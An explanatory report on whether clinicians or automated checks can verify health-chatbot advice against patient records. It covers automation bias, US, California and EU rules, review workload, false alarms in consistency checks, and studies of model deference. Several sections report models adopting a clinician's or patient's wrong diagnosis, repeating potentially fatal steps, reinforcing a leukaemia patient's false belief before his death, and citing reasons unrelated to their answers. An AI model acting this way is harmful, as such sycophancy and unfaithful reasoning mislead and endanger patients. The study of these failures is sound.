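To measure automation bias with a chatbot, researchers need a trial in which everyone has the AI but only some people get wrong advice from it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes such a trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive a language model's recommendations with or without errors, and compared how well the two groups diagnosed. The physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model, so they should have been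 well prepared to resist bad advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised test of a nudge, a small prompt or design change meant to make physicians check unreliable advice more closely. In that test, 72 AI-trained physicians each worked through six cases.

A designer could also hide the AI's opinion from the physician at first. The physician would read the patient's account and test results, write down a diagnosis, and only then see the AI's. This is the same precaution as hiding the documented diagnosis from the AI, and it should make the physician's agreement stronger evidence that the AI is right. It would also slow down each review.

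### What the law requires

The rules on AI medical advice depend heavily on who reads it. The FDA's guidance, California's law on AI-written messages and the EU's guidance on medical software do not require a clinician to approve each answer from a consumer chatbot.

For clinicians' tools in the United States, Congress has excluded some software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions, which the FDA interprets in its guidance:

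- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the last condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a proper review. In one FDA example close to the 58-year-old's case, software uses a patient's BNP, blood pressure, weight and smoking history to predict future heart problems for a professional to consider. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against this software, but it would still oversee the software if it predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours.

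This exclusion doesn't cover consumer assistants. According to the guidance, software that makes such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. So device law could apply to a suggestion of heart failure made to a patient but not to the same suggestion made to a doctor.

In practice this may change little for the patient. The FDA still has older policies of not enforcing the device rules for some software, and the guidance itself isn't binding. Even full enforcement wouldn't necessarily mean that a clinician reviews the chatbot's suggestions before the patient sees them, because patients can use some devices by themselves.

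The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The law doesn't require clinician review, but it encourages it by letting providers leave out both the notice and the instructions if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message.

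Morgan Lewis' *California law requiring disclaimers by healthcare providers using GenAI will affect providers* (2024) explains that messages about appointments and bills are exempt. The state's medical boards have authority over physicians who break the rule. A hospital that answers patients through an assistant such as Emmie would probably have to comply, but OpenAI probably wouldn't when it answers patients directly, because it isn't a clinic.

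In the EU, a health assistant is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating individual patients. This reading comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), which isn't legally binding. It applies whether the user is a doctor or a patient. Software that only stores records or gives general information not directed at an individual doesn't count as a device.

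The maker's intention includes what it claims in its advertising. A company that invites people to ask its assistant what their symptoms mean may therefore be treated as intending it for diagnosis, even if a notice says the assistant is "not for diagnosis".

Device software also gets a risk class based on the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An assistant that suggests or rules out heart failure would probably be in class IIb or III.

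### Whether there are enough clinicians

The biggest practical objection is the number of people asking questions. OpenAI put the number who ask about health and wellness at 230 million a week in January and 300 million in July. If a clinician spent two minutes reviewing one answer per person, January's reviews would take about 7.7 million hours a week, which is full-time work for about 190,000 clinicians at 40 hours each. July's would take 10 million hours a week. Many people ask more than one question, and these figures cover only one company.

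Two minutes is also an optimistic estimate. The clinicians in the VeriFact study needed longer than that to check a single statement against a patient's notes. In the AMIE test, a review took about 60% as much physician time as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that ratio, a two-minute review would correspond to a consultation of three minutes and 20 seconds.

Defenders of the view reply that clinicians need to review only diagnoses and treatments. Nobody needs a doctor to approve an answer about how much fibre lentils contain. Nobody has published the share of questions that would remain, so the shares below are only illustrations, using the January figure:

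| Share of users whose answer needs review | Hours a week at 2 minutes | Hours a week at 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.7 million | 57.5 million |
| 10% | 770,000 | 5.75 million |
| 1% | 77,000 | 575,000 |

At 10% and two minutes per review, the work would require about 19,000 full-time clinicians, which is expensive but imaginable for a worldwide service. At 15 minutes per review, roughly the time it takes to read a new intensive-care patient's record, it would require about 144,000.

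In the earlier example of 1,000 suggestions, a clinician who also reviewed the 865 without a flag would encounter 10 more errors and catch about 7 of them. At two minutes per review, that is about four hours of work per error caught. Under the expected-harm rule, the extra reviews are worthwhile only if the errors are harmful enough to justify that time.

Limiting review to diagnosis and treatment also means that, with this many users, software would have to sort the questions, so the defenders would still be relying on an automatic trigger. Sorting by topic should be easier than detecting errors, because it doesn't require judging whether an answer is right. But people disagree about what counts as advice. When three raters labelled 1,309 of AMIE's earlier replies for individual medical advice, they agreed on 80%. One borderline reply in the later test suggested that a patient keep a more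 detailed log of blood-pressure readings. Software could also easily misclassify the 58-year-old's question about getting breathless on the stairs as a question about fitness.

Patients would also have to wait for approval. The 58-year-old can probably wait until the evening for a message about a heart scan, but a patient who is breathless at rest needs advice immediately. AMIE's definition of individual advice includes any recommendation tailored to the patient, so a strict version of the rule would hold back "call 911" until a physician had read it. A designer would have to let emergency advice through without a clinician checking it first.

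## How often the check itself is wrong

Clinicians can't review every answer health assistants give patients, so software would have to choose which answers clinicians review. If it raises false alarms, patients make needless visits and may start to ignore the warnings. If it misses a conflict, the patient gets wrong advice without a warning.

The worked example assumed that the check flags 10% of sound suggestions and 80% of wrong ones. None of the studies described here measured those rates for an assistant connected to a patient's record. Most, like the test of VeriFact, measured how often software labels individual claims correctly.

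### What causes false alarms

In a false alarm, the check reports a conflict that doesn't exist. Usually the software has misread the record or read only part of it.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Another provider holds the record | The assistant mentions the patient's knee operation. Another hospital did it, and the software treats the missing entry as a conflict. |
| The software uses an outdated fact | The assistant says the patient's potassium is normal, which was true in June. The software compares this with a high result from January. |
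| The software reads a past condition as current | The assistant says the patient is not anaemic. The software finds "anaemia" in a note about a pregnancy ten years ago. |
| The software reads a relative's illness as the patient's | The assistant says the patient has never had cancer. The software finds "breast cancer (mother)". |
| The software reads "possible" as "confirmed" | The assistant says no doctor has diagnosed gout. The software finds "possible gout". |

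The same misreadings can hide real conflicts. If the assistant wrongly told the patient that she had once had breast cancer, software that mistook her mother's cancer for hers would approve the statement.

Sorting events by time can prevent some of these mistakes. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes EHR-Inspector, which compares hospital notes with the same patient's tables of test results, drugs and other data. The tables mostly cover the current hospital stay, so the software first labels each item in a note as past, active or planned, and checks only the active ones. When the researchers removed this step, precision fell from 72% to 63%, mainly because the software picked up many irrelevant items.

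Software can also raise a false alarm when it separates a sentence from its context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives an example about the programming language Plankalkül. The source sentence stated that "it" was not implemented until 1998, and only the previous sentence named the language. A model that compared the single sentence with the full claim judged the claim unsupported. The same error could occur with a medical note in which "It was stopped in March" follows a sentence that names the drug.

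Sometimes nearly all the alarms of one kind are false. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) had three language models write 4,500 summaries of invented menstrual-health records. One check flagged diseases that appeared in a summary but not in the record. Nearly everything it flagged was the word "pregnancy" or "ectopic pregnancy" in a harmless explanation of fertility. With those two terms excluded, it flagged at most 0.6% of the summaries from any model and setting. But excluding a term is risky in a real product, because an ectopic pregnancy is an emergency and the software would no longer flag it if the assistant wrongly suggested one.

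Another check by Ayadi and colleagues compared each statement only with the patient's record, so it flagged correct definitions of medical terms. They fixed this by also accepting support from the definitions they had given the model. No clinician checked the results of either test.

### What causes missed conflicts

The search may miss the relevant entry. For example, the assistant might tell the 58-year-old that they have never had a heart scan when a report from two years ago describes one. If the software doesn't retrieve that report, it will find nothing that contradicts the statement.

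Kwon and colleagues examined 100 of EHR-Inspector's errors for each of four language models. The most common error with every model was stopping the search too early. In another kind of error, the software found the table's entry for "Heart Rate" but searched for "HR" and got no results.

The search can also return an old error in the records as support for a suggestion, such as an asthma diagnosis that a specialist has since ruled out. Preferring the newest note would help, but not if a doctor had copied the old diagnosis into a later note.

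A claim-by-claim check also always misses omissions, such as the asthma missing from the 58-year-old's answer. Some are dangerous. An assistant might recommend ibuprofen for a sore knee without mentioning the patient's kidney disease, which ibuprofen can make worse.

To find omissions, Ayadi and colleagues took a fixed list of important items from each record, such as sleep and resting heart rate, and tested whether the summary stated each one. On average, the test marked 13% to 29% of the items as missing, depending on the model and its instructions. Some of these were probably false alarms, since a summary could fail the test by explaining a result in general terms instead of repeating the number. A fixed list is much harder to write for a full medical record, because a good answer about a sore knee should leave out nearly everything in the record.

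It is also easy to miss when a summary leaves out a record's uncertainty. When a record was incomplete or uncertain, the summaries stated an average of 24 to 30% of the affected claims without a word such as "may" or "likely", though counting such words is a crude test. A check that ignores uncertainty would accept "you have asthma" when the note says "possible asthma".

### Entailment and support

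Many checks test whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true whenever the first is. In an example from *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024), a note that a left pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) has grown since the last scan entails that the patient has an effusion on the left.

Evidence can support a claim without entailing it. Evidence *E* supports a claim *H* if it makes *H* more likely, that is, if *P*(*H* | *E*) > *P*(*H*). If *E* entails *H*, then *P*(*H* | *E*) = 1. Evidence that makes a claim less likely undermines it, but contradicts it only if it rules the claim out.

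At least in news articles, most sentences that support a claim do not entail it. Mor-Lan and Levi (2024), in *Exploring Factual Entailment with NLI*, labelled 1,507 pairs of sentences both for support or undermining and for entailment or contradiction. Of the pairs where one sentence supported the other, 84% were not entailments, and of the pairs where one undermined the other, 63% were not contradictions.

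They also labelled 500 pairs from a standard dataset for training and testing entailment models. The figures for those pairs were only 32% and 2%, because people had written the second sentence of each pair to fit its label. A model can therefore do well on such a dataset with little practice on evidence that is suggestive but inconclusive. Much medical evidence is of this kind, though the shares may differ in medical records.

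The 58-year-old's raised BNP supports heart failure but doesn't entail it. A normal heart scan from last week would make the diagnosis less likely without contradicting it, since some kinds of heart failure are hard to see on a scan. A strict entailment check would treat both findings as gaps, so a patient with a raised BNP would get the same result as one with a normal scan.

A check for support could tell those patients apart, but it would need medical knowledge and a cut-off for when to warn. Flagging every diagnosis that some entry made slightly less likely would cause a great many false alarms, but flagging only the nearly impossible ones would miss most of the useful warnings. Mor-Lan and Levi's labels don't measure how strong the support is, so they can't be used to set the cut-off. A designer could use entailment for facts such as drug doses and a separate test of support for diagnoses,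 and word the two kinds of warning differently.

### Different claims from the same text

The model that splits an answer into claims can also affect the result. Munnangi and colleagues had four models split 2,168 clinical notes from three US hospital systems. For discharge summaries, o1-mini produced an average of 1.55 claims per sentence, GPT-4o 1.30, Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.98 and Llama 3 8B 0.60. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

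The score depends on how many claims the answer is split into. Suppose an answer contains one invented fact. If one model splits the answer into 10 claims and another splits it into 26, the same answer is 90% supported with the first model and 96% with the second.

Splitting text into claims can also lose information. When expert reviewers checked the claims from 20 notes, only one set captured everything in its note. GPT-4o's claims in that review were all correct, so its main fault was leaving things out. Llama 3 produced claims for only about a fifth of the sentences in progress notes and discharge summaries. If a model skipped that much of an assistant's answer, most of the answer would go unchecked, and the patient might still see a high score.

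Munnangi and colleagues also measured how well GPT-4o judged whether one text entails another, using 1,036 pairs of texts that clinicians had labelled. It accepted 96% of the pairs that the clinicians considered entailed and wrongly rejected about 4%. Of the pairs it accepted, 14% were not entailed according to the clinicians. The labels were not perfect either, since agreement between clinicians was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

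### Notes that don't match the patient's own data

A check also needs a consistent record to compare with. In *EHRCon*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested how consistent hospital records are. Their annotators compared 4,101 items in 105 notes with each patient's tables. The notes came from MIMIC-III, the same collection of intensive-care records that VeriFact used. The items were mostly numbers, such as a white blood cell count, and events, such as starting an antibiotic.

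The 2026 study extended this to 8,042 items, including statements that need interpretation. To check "bradycardia" (a slow heartbeat), for example, an annotator has to look at the heart rates in the table and decide whether they were low enough. Both studies found that more than a quarter of the items were inconsistent with the tables:

| Type of note | Inconsistent items, 2024 | Inconsistent items, 2026 |
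|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 727 of 1,908 (38%) | 1,456 of 3,497 (42%) |
| Physicians' notes | 300 of 1,530 (20%) | 453 of 2,841 (16%) |
| Nursing notes | 141 of 663 (21%) | 286 of 1,704 (17%) |
| All notes | 1,168 of 4,101 (28%) | 2,195 of 8,042 (27%) |

The similar totals are weaker confirmation than they look. The two sets have the same number of notes of each type, with the same average lengths, so they are probably the same notes.

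Many of the inconsistencies would not matter to a patient. In the 2024 study, 56% of the inconsistencies involved time, and 58% of those were differences of exactly one hour. One-hour differences made up about a third of the total. Kwon and colleagues suggest the record software may have caused some of them. The people who prepared MIMIC-III also altered the data to protect patients' privacy, which may have introduced mismatches that weren't in the hospital's own records.

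The annotators also counted gaps as inconsistencies. If a note mentioned high blood pressure and the diagnosis table didn't, they marked the item inconsistent, even though nothing in the table ruled it out. The 28% therefore includes items missing from the tables as well as items the tables contradict. They didn't assume that either the note or the table was correct.

These results still matter for a patient's assistant. If the assistant copies a fact correctly from a discharge summary, but the check compares it only with the tables, the check could still report a conflict. Searching both notes and tables would help, but the software would then need a third result for cases where parts of the record contradict each other.

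Finding these mismatches automatically is still difficult. With the best of its four language models, EHR-Inspector found and correctly labelled 73% to 80% of the annotators' items, depending on the type of note. These figures come from lenient scoring, which accepted any reasonable interpretation. For example, if a note mentioned the right wrist and the table only the right arm, either "consistent" or "inconsistent" counted as correct. Under strict scoring, the range was 65% to 73%.

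### A test with separate checkers

Giving different kinds of mistake to different checkers can reduce errors. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, built a system with seven checkers. Six each look for one kind of problem: false medical facts, bad citations, faulty logic, details of the user's question that the answer ignored or distorted, unsafe advice, and failure to follow instructions. The seventh covers anything else. A coordinating model always calls the fact and safety checkers, calls others when they seem relevant, and combines their findings into one verdict.

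The researchers tested the system on 260 cases, 131 meant to be bad and 129 meant to be good. It judged 81.9% of them correctly. It flagged 83.2% of the bad cases, and 79.8% of its flags were correct, which implies that it also flagged about one in five of the good cases.

The test set may have been easier than cases in practice. The bad cases came from questions that had already led GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to give false answers, and a physician removed the ambiguous ones. The good cases were near-ideal answers from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with grading criteria from physicians, and a physician removed any with errors. The test therefore had few borderline answers, and the good and bad cases may have differed in style as well as accuracy. It also didn't use patients' records, so it didn't measure how well the system detects conflicts with them.

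Half the answers in the test were bad, so a larger share of the flags were correct than would be in ordinary use. Suppose only 5% of 1,000 answers are bad and the system performs as it did in the test. It would flag about 42 of the 50 bad answers and 190 of the 950 good ones, so only 18% of its flags would be correct.

The choice of model also made a large difference. The system's agreement with physicians, where 0 again means chance, was 0.638 with OpenAI's models and 0.369 with Anthropic's Claude models. Because the test set was balanced, the lower figure means the Claude version was right on only about 68% of cases. A developer who replaces the model behind a check should therefore measure the check's error rates again.

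Known error rates can at least correct an average. Pan and colleagues used the Rogan–Gladen estimator for this when they compared 15 models:

*true error rate* = (*share flagged* − *false-alarm rate*) / (*detection rate* − *false-alarm rate*)

If a check that catches 83% of bad answers and wrongly flags 20% of good ones flagged 24% of an assistant's answers, only about 6% of all the assistant's answers would be bad. This estimate helps a developer judge the assistant's overall performance, but a patient can't use it to tell whether their own warning is false.

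### How small errors add up

A low error rate per claim can still produce a false alarm in most long answers. Suppose an answer contains 30 true claims, and the check has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 pass is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79%. With the 4% rate from GPT-4o's entailment test, it would be 71%.

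The chance of a false alarm also depends on how many claims the software splits the answer into. If the check wrongly flags 5% of true claims, an answer split into 10 claims has a 40% chance of a false alarm, and the same answer split into 26 claims has a 74% chance. To keep the chance to 5% for a 30-claim answer, the check could wrongly flag only about one true claim in 585.

Real errors are often correlated. If the software fails to retrieve one visit note, it may wrongly flag every claim that came from it. Some patients will also get many more false alarms than others, especially if their records are spread across several hospitals. The average rate per claim is 5% in every row below:

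| Assumption | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| All 30 errors are independent | 79% |
| Half the patients have a 1% false-alarm rate per claim and half have 9% | 60% |
| The claims fall into ten groups of three, and the software gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong | 40% |
| Only five serious claims can trigger a warning, and their errors are independent | 23% |

Correlation lowers the share of answers with a false alarm because more of the errors occur together. But the average can hide a large difference between patients. In the second row, the chance of a false alarm is 26% for patients with good records and 94% for the others, who would soon learn to ignore the check.

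The last row shows the effect of a severity filter, which reports only conflicts that could change the patient's care. For most blood tests, the filter could ignore a one-hour difference in the recorded time. It should report that difference for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, because doctors repeat the test within hours to see whether the level is rising. Deciding which conflicts to report therefore requires medical judgement, and the filter can get this wrong.

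A severity filter removes real conflicts about minor matters along with false alarms, so the remaining warnings aren't necessarily more reliable. To make them more reliable, the software could recheck each flagged claim with a different method, such as a new search or a database query. If the second check cleared half of the false alarms, the chance of at least one false alarm among the five serious claims would fall from 23% to about 12%. The second check would also clear some real conflicts, so the developer would have to measure how many.

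The warning should also show the entry that triggered it. A patient who sees "breast cancer (mother)" can dismiss that false alarm without visiting the doctor.

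## Whether agreement with the record shows that the advice is right

Even an error-free check would show only that the assistant's advice matches the record. Whether the match should reassure the patient depends on how the assistant produced the advice.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement is evidence only if the assistant could have disagreed. More exactly, the assistant has to agree with correct diagnoses more often than with wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

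*odds that the diagnosis is right, after agreement* = *odds before* × *P*(agrees | right) / *P*(agrees | wrong)

Suppose 85% of documented diagnoses are right. The other percentages below are also invented.

| How the assistant works | Agrees when the diagnosis is right | Agrees when it is wrong | Chance the diagnosis is right, after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hasn't seen the diagnosis | 80% | 20% | 96% |
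| It has seen the diagnosis and leans towards it | 95% | 75% | 88% |
| It copies the diagnosis | 100% | 100% | 85% |

An assistant can reasonably lean towards the record. Most documented diagnoses in this example are right, so taking them into account will probably improve its advice on average. But its agreement then gives the patient much weaker evidence that this particular diagnosis is right.

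### How a clinician's opinion changes the answer

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how strongly models lean towards a clinician's opinion. They used 61 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. They ran these on 21 configurations of eight models, where a configuration is a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons before answering. Each configuration answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

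- The model saw only the description of the case.
- The model also saw an expert's list of possible diagnoses, including the correct one, and the expert's proposed next steps.
- The model saw the same list without the correct diagnosis, along with next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose.

When the model was given a clinician's opinion, it was instructed to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician, but its answers still moved towards the clinician's. The share of runs with at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the equivalent share for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

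When given the expert's list, all 21 configurations included the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. But the correct diagnosis was on that list, so a model could improve just by copying it, and Lopez and colleagues say they can't separate copying from better reasoning.

The misleading list made models include the correct diagnosis less often, by 5.4 points on average. The effect ranged from a loss of 29.8 points for GPT-4o to almost no change for Gemini 3 Pro. The list left out the correct diagnosis but gave no argument against it. If the 58-year-old actually has heart failure, the record could mislead an assistant in the same way, because it lists asthma and doesn't mention heart failure.

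All eight models now have successors, so these figures don't describe current assistants. The configurations that resisted best were mostly those that reasoned longest, which is encouraging for newer models. However, some models may have been trained on the published cases. That would have helped them keep the correct diagnosis, so the test may understate the problem.

Lopez and colleagues also had the clinician argue with the model. If the model had chosen a wrong diagnosis, the clinician argued for the correct one. If it had chosen correctly, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one.

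| Model | Accepted the correct diagnosis | Accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3 80B without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

By the formula above, GPT-4o's agreement after an argument provides almost no evidence, because its ratio is only 1.03. GPT-5 with reasoning has a ratio of about four, but it rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct arguments. These ratios are rough because the two columns come from different runs.

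Models also differed in how they responded to a clinician who gave no reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis in 43% of runs when the clinician argued for a wrong one and in 74% when the clinician merely asserted it. GPT-5 without reasoning gave way more often to argument (46%) than to assertion (17%). An entry on a problem list is also a bare assertion, so a designer would have to test how a particular model responds to one.

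### Making the model less deferential

Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model about the clinician's uncertainty helped. They tested three models under three conditions: adding the sentence "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's opinion, adding an instruction that described the clinician as inexperienced, and adding both. The misleading list had lowered the score of GPT-5 without reasoning by 10.4 points, and each of these changes eliminated that loss. The models still benefited from the expert's list.

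The changes did less to stop the most dangerous advice. Clinicians had rated the inexperienced doctor's next steps by the harm they could do. Before the changes, GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 answers. Afterwards, it repeated 37.0% to 51.9% of them, depending on the wording.

More reasoning also reduced GPT-5's loss from the misleading list, to between 1.7 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no such pattern, though they had less to lose.

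A designer could apply the same idea to the record by giving the model the entry as "asthma, basis not recorded". For many entries, that would be more accurate than "asthma" alone. But Lopez and colleagues tested opinions in a conversation, not entries in a record, so the effect may not carry over.

For models that defer heavily to clinicians, one recommendation is to get the model's own list of diagnoses before the clinician shares an opinion, much like hiding the documented diagnosis. The model can still drift towards the clinician's view when it combines the two, so the designer should judge agreement by the original list.

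### When the patient pushes back

Patients usually know what their doctors have told them, so the assistant can still learn the recorded diagnosis from the patient when it is hidden in the record the assistant sees. The 58-year-old might answer a suggestion of heart failure with "No, my doctor says it's asthma." If the assistant then switches to asthma, its final answer will match the record because the patient objected.

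*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models give way like this. Nine models diagnosed 1,391 cases, with another model playing the patient. The patient then insisted on a particular diagnosis over three more turns, without adding any symptoms or test results. The wrong diagnoses ranged from a close alternative to a disease the researchers had made up.

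On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was a close alternative to the correct one. Asthma and heart failure would probably count as close because both can cause breathlessness and wheezing.

The researchers included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which they describe as the current free models of the two most widely used chat assistants. Both did better than most, but Claude Sonnet 5 still adopted a close alternative in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, while the older Gemma 3 27B did so half the time.

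Models also changed their answers when the patient expressed mild doubt without naming another disease. This changed the leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average. Models did this even when they had been confident. After such an objection, MedGemma 27B, a model with medical training, changed 27% of the diagnoses it had rated most certain, and Llama 3.1 8B changed 93.5%.

When patients in the study only asked a neutral question, GPT-5.6 Luna still abandoned 19.5% of its most confident diagnoses, so some of its changes under pressure would probably have happened anyway. For Claude Sonnet 5, the objection clearly mattered, because the researchers' measure of change in its list of diagnoses was about four times as high after an objection as after a neutral question.

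When patients insisted on a close alternative, the changes lowered each of the two newer models' accuracy on the exam-style questions by about 12 percentage points. The patients were simulated and used more medical language than most people would, and the models ran with extended reasoning turned off.

Manoranjan and colleagues cite the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic leukaemia. A chatbot supported his false belief that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. He refused the treatment, agreed to it too late and died of the cancer.

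The software could store the assistant's first diagnosis and what the patient said before any change, so that a concession to the patient isn't mistaken for independent agreement with the record. If the assistant changes its diagnosis after the patient says "I only wheeze around cats", that may be good reasoning, because the patient has supplied new evidence. But a change after "I really don't think it's my heart" should not count as support for the record.

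### When a model reads what another model wrote

An error can also reach the assistant through the notes. Hospitals already use AI to draft visit notes and discharge summaries. If a draft contains a diagnosis that nobody made and a busy doctor signs the note, the diagnosis becomes part of the record. A patient's assistant may later read the note and repeat the diagnosis. VeriFact would probably label the statement Supported, because the diagnosis is now in the record.

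Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested part of this loop by planting diagnoses in the records of 300 hospital patients. An AI model rewrote a passage in one note to include a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record, worded as a possibility. A second model then read the whole record and summarised the patient's hospital stay. For comparison, it also summarised a version with the same rewritten passage minus the diagnosis.

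Gemma 4 26B, the main model tested, repeated 24.6% of planted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that seldom do, though the difference could be due to chance. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. When a different model wrote the planted text, and wrote less of it, Gemma repeated about 8 to 10%.

The models nearly always kept the uncertainty, presenting the diagnosis as possible rather than confirmed. That makes the error less dangerous, but the doubt may disappear if someone later records the diagnosis as a billing code.

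A possible diagnosis can also lead to treatment or tests. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 of the planted diagnoses and judged 14 unsupported by the record. Seven of those had reappeared in a summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The problem didn't show up in standard summary-quality scores.

Liu and colleagues tested only one round of copying, but a real record could go through many. If each new summary has a 25% chance of repeating a planted diagnosis, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of four summaries repeats it is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Each copy may also make the next one more likely. An assistant that finds the diagnosis in three notes could mistake them for three doctors' opinions.

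AI-written summaries caused a smaller problem even without planted errors. When they made up half the record, Gemma's own summaries scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, than when the record contained the same amount of copied human text instead. Having AI reword the copied notes made no measurable difference, so the drop came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style. It was about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model.

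The records in this study are from before hospitals used language models, so Liu and colleagues had to generate all the AI-written text themselves. They tested only models they could run on their own computers. The results show that copying can happen, but not how common it is in today's hospitals.

If AI-written passages in notes were labeled, software could trace each diagnosis to its earliest appearance and count all later copies as one source.

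### Asking the same model again

A developer can check for weak answers by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers vary, as semantic entropy does. This can catch mistakes that a model makes only occasionally. It works less well when a record entry is misleading, because every run uses the same entry.

Lopez and colleagues' results show both effects. They kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of a model's 20 answers to a case. Before filtering, the models repeated an average of 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps, and only 5.3% passed the filter. The filter kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps.

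The improvement for a user would be smaller than those figures suggest. The 32.1% includes any step that appeared in at least one of 20 answers, while a user normally sees only one answer. The filter also failed when a model gave the same bad advice consistently. With GPT-4o, 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps still passed the filter.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) argue in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* that consistent answers can be a sign of poor reasoning. They gave six models 150 medical exam questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then used software to remove one concept at a time from the question and ask it again. If the answer changed, they counted the removed concept as a real cause of the original answer.

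By this test, only 23.3% of the cited concepts had actually influenced the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%), and lower when a model answered more consistently. Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct, consistent answers through shortcuts and then give reasons that played no part in them.

The test can miss a real cause when several pieces of evidence point the same way. For example, a simple program might diagnose heart failure whenever a patient has at least two of three findings: breathlessness, swollen ankles and a raised BNP. If the patient has all three, removing any one leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so the program would score 0% even though it used only those findings. Easy questions tend to contain more of this overlapping evidence, and models answer them more accurately and consistently. That alone could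 produce both patterns Bolla and colleagues found.

The test's results can also include false causes, because an unstable answer may change regardless of what the software removes. The researchers didn't repeat the unchanged question as a control, but their other results give a rough idea of what that would have shown. If a model gives its most common answer in 73% of runs, a second run has at most a 73% chance of matching the first, so at least 27% of answers would change with nothing removed.

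| Model | Answers that would change with nothing removed | Answers that changed when a concept was removed |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | At least 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | At least 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | At least 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | At least 9% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | At least 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | At least 27% | 28% |

The middle column is calculated from the published consistency figures and assumes that answers varied as much in the removal test as in the repeated runs. For OpenBioLLM, random variation could explain nearly the whole result. Such variation would also make less consistent models appear to have more real causes, the link that Bolla and colleagues interpret as a warning about consistency.

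One of the paper's examples points to the same problem. The software counted "DiGeorge syndrome" as a real cause of GPT-4o-mini's answer about a newborn, but the case as quoted never mentions the syndrome. If the term wasn't there to remove, the answer must have changed for some other reason.

Overlapping evidence makes the 23.3% figure too low and random variation makes it too high, so the true share could be higher or lower. The study doesn't show that consistent answers are less trustworthy. A better reason for caution is Lopez and colleagues' finding that a model can repeat a clinician's harmful advice in most of its answers.

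### Asking a second model

Bolla and colleagues suggest that agreement between models can be an illusion, even though a second model may seem more independent than a second answer from the same one. They found that pairs of models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited.

The low overlap doesn't show much by itself. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the concepts it cited overlapped with those in its earlier answers by only about 3 to 14%. If two models reached the same diagnosis from different evidence, that would, if anything, support the diagnosis more strongly.

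Whether the models make the same mistakes matters more, and the published counts suggest that some do. MiniMax answered 128 of the 150 questions correctly and MedGemma 133, and they gave the same answer on 141 (94%). They can't both have been right on more than 128, so they must have chosen the same wrong answer at least 13 times. At least 9% of their shared answers were therefore wrong, compared with 11% of MedGemma's answers overall, so agreement from MiniMax would barely have reduced the chance of error.

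This calculation assumes that the counts come from the same set of answers, and a few of the shared "errors" could be mistakes in the exam's answer key. But Siam and colleagues found a similar result in their chest X-ray test, where two models were right hardly more often when they agreed.

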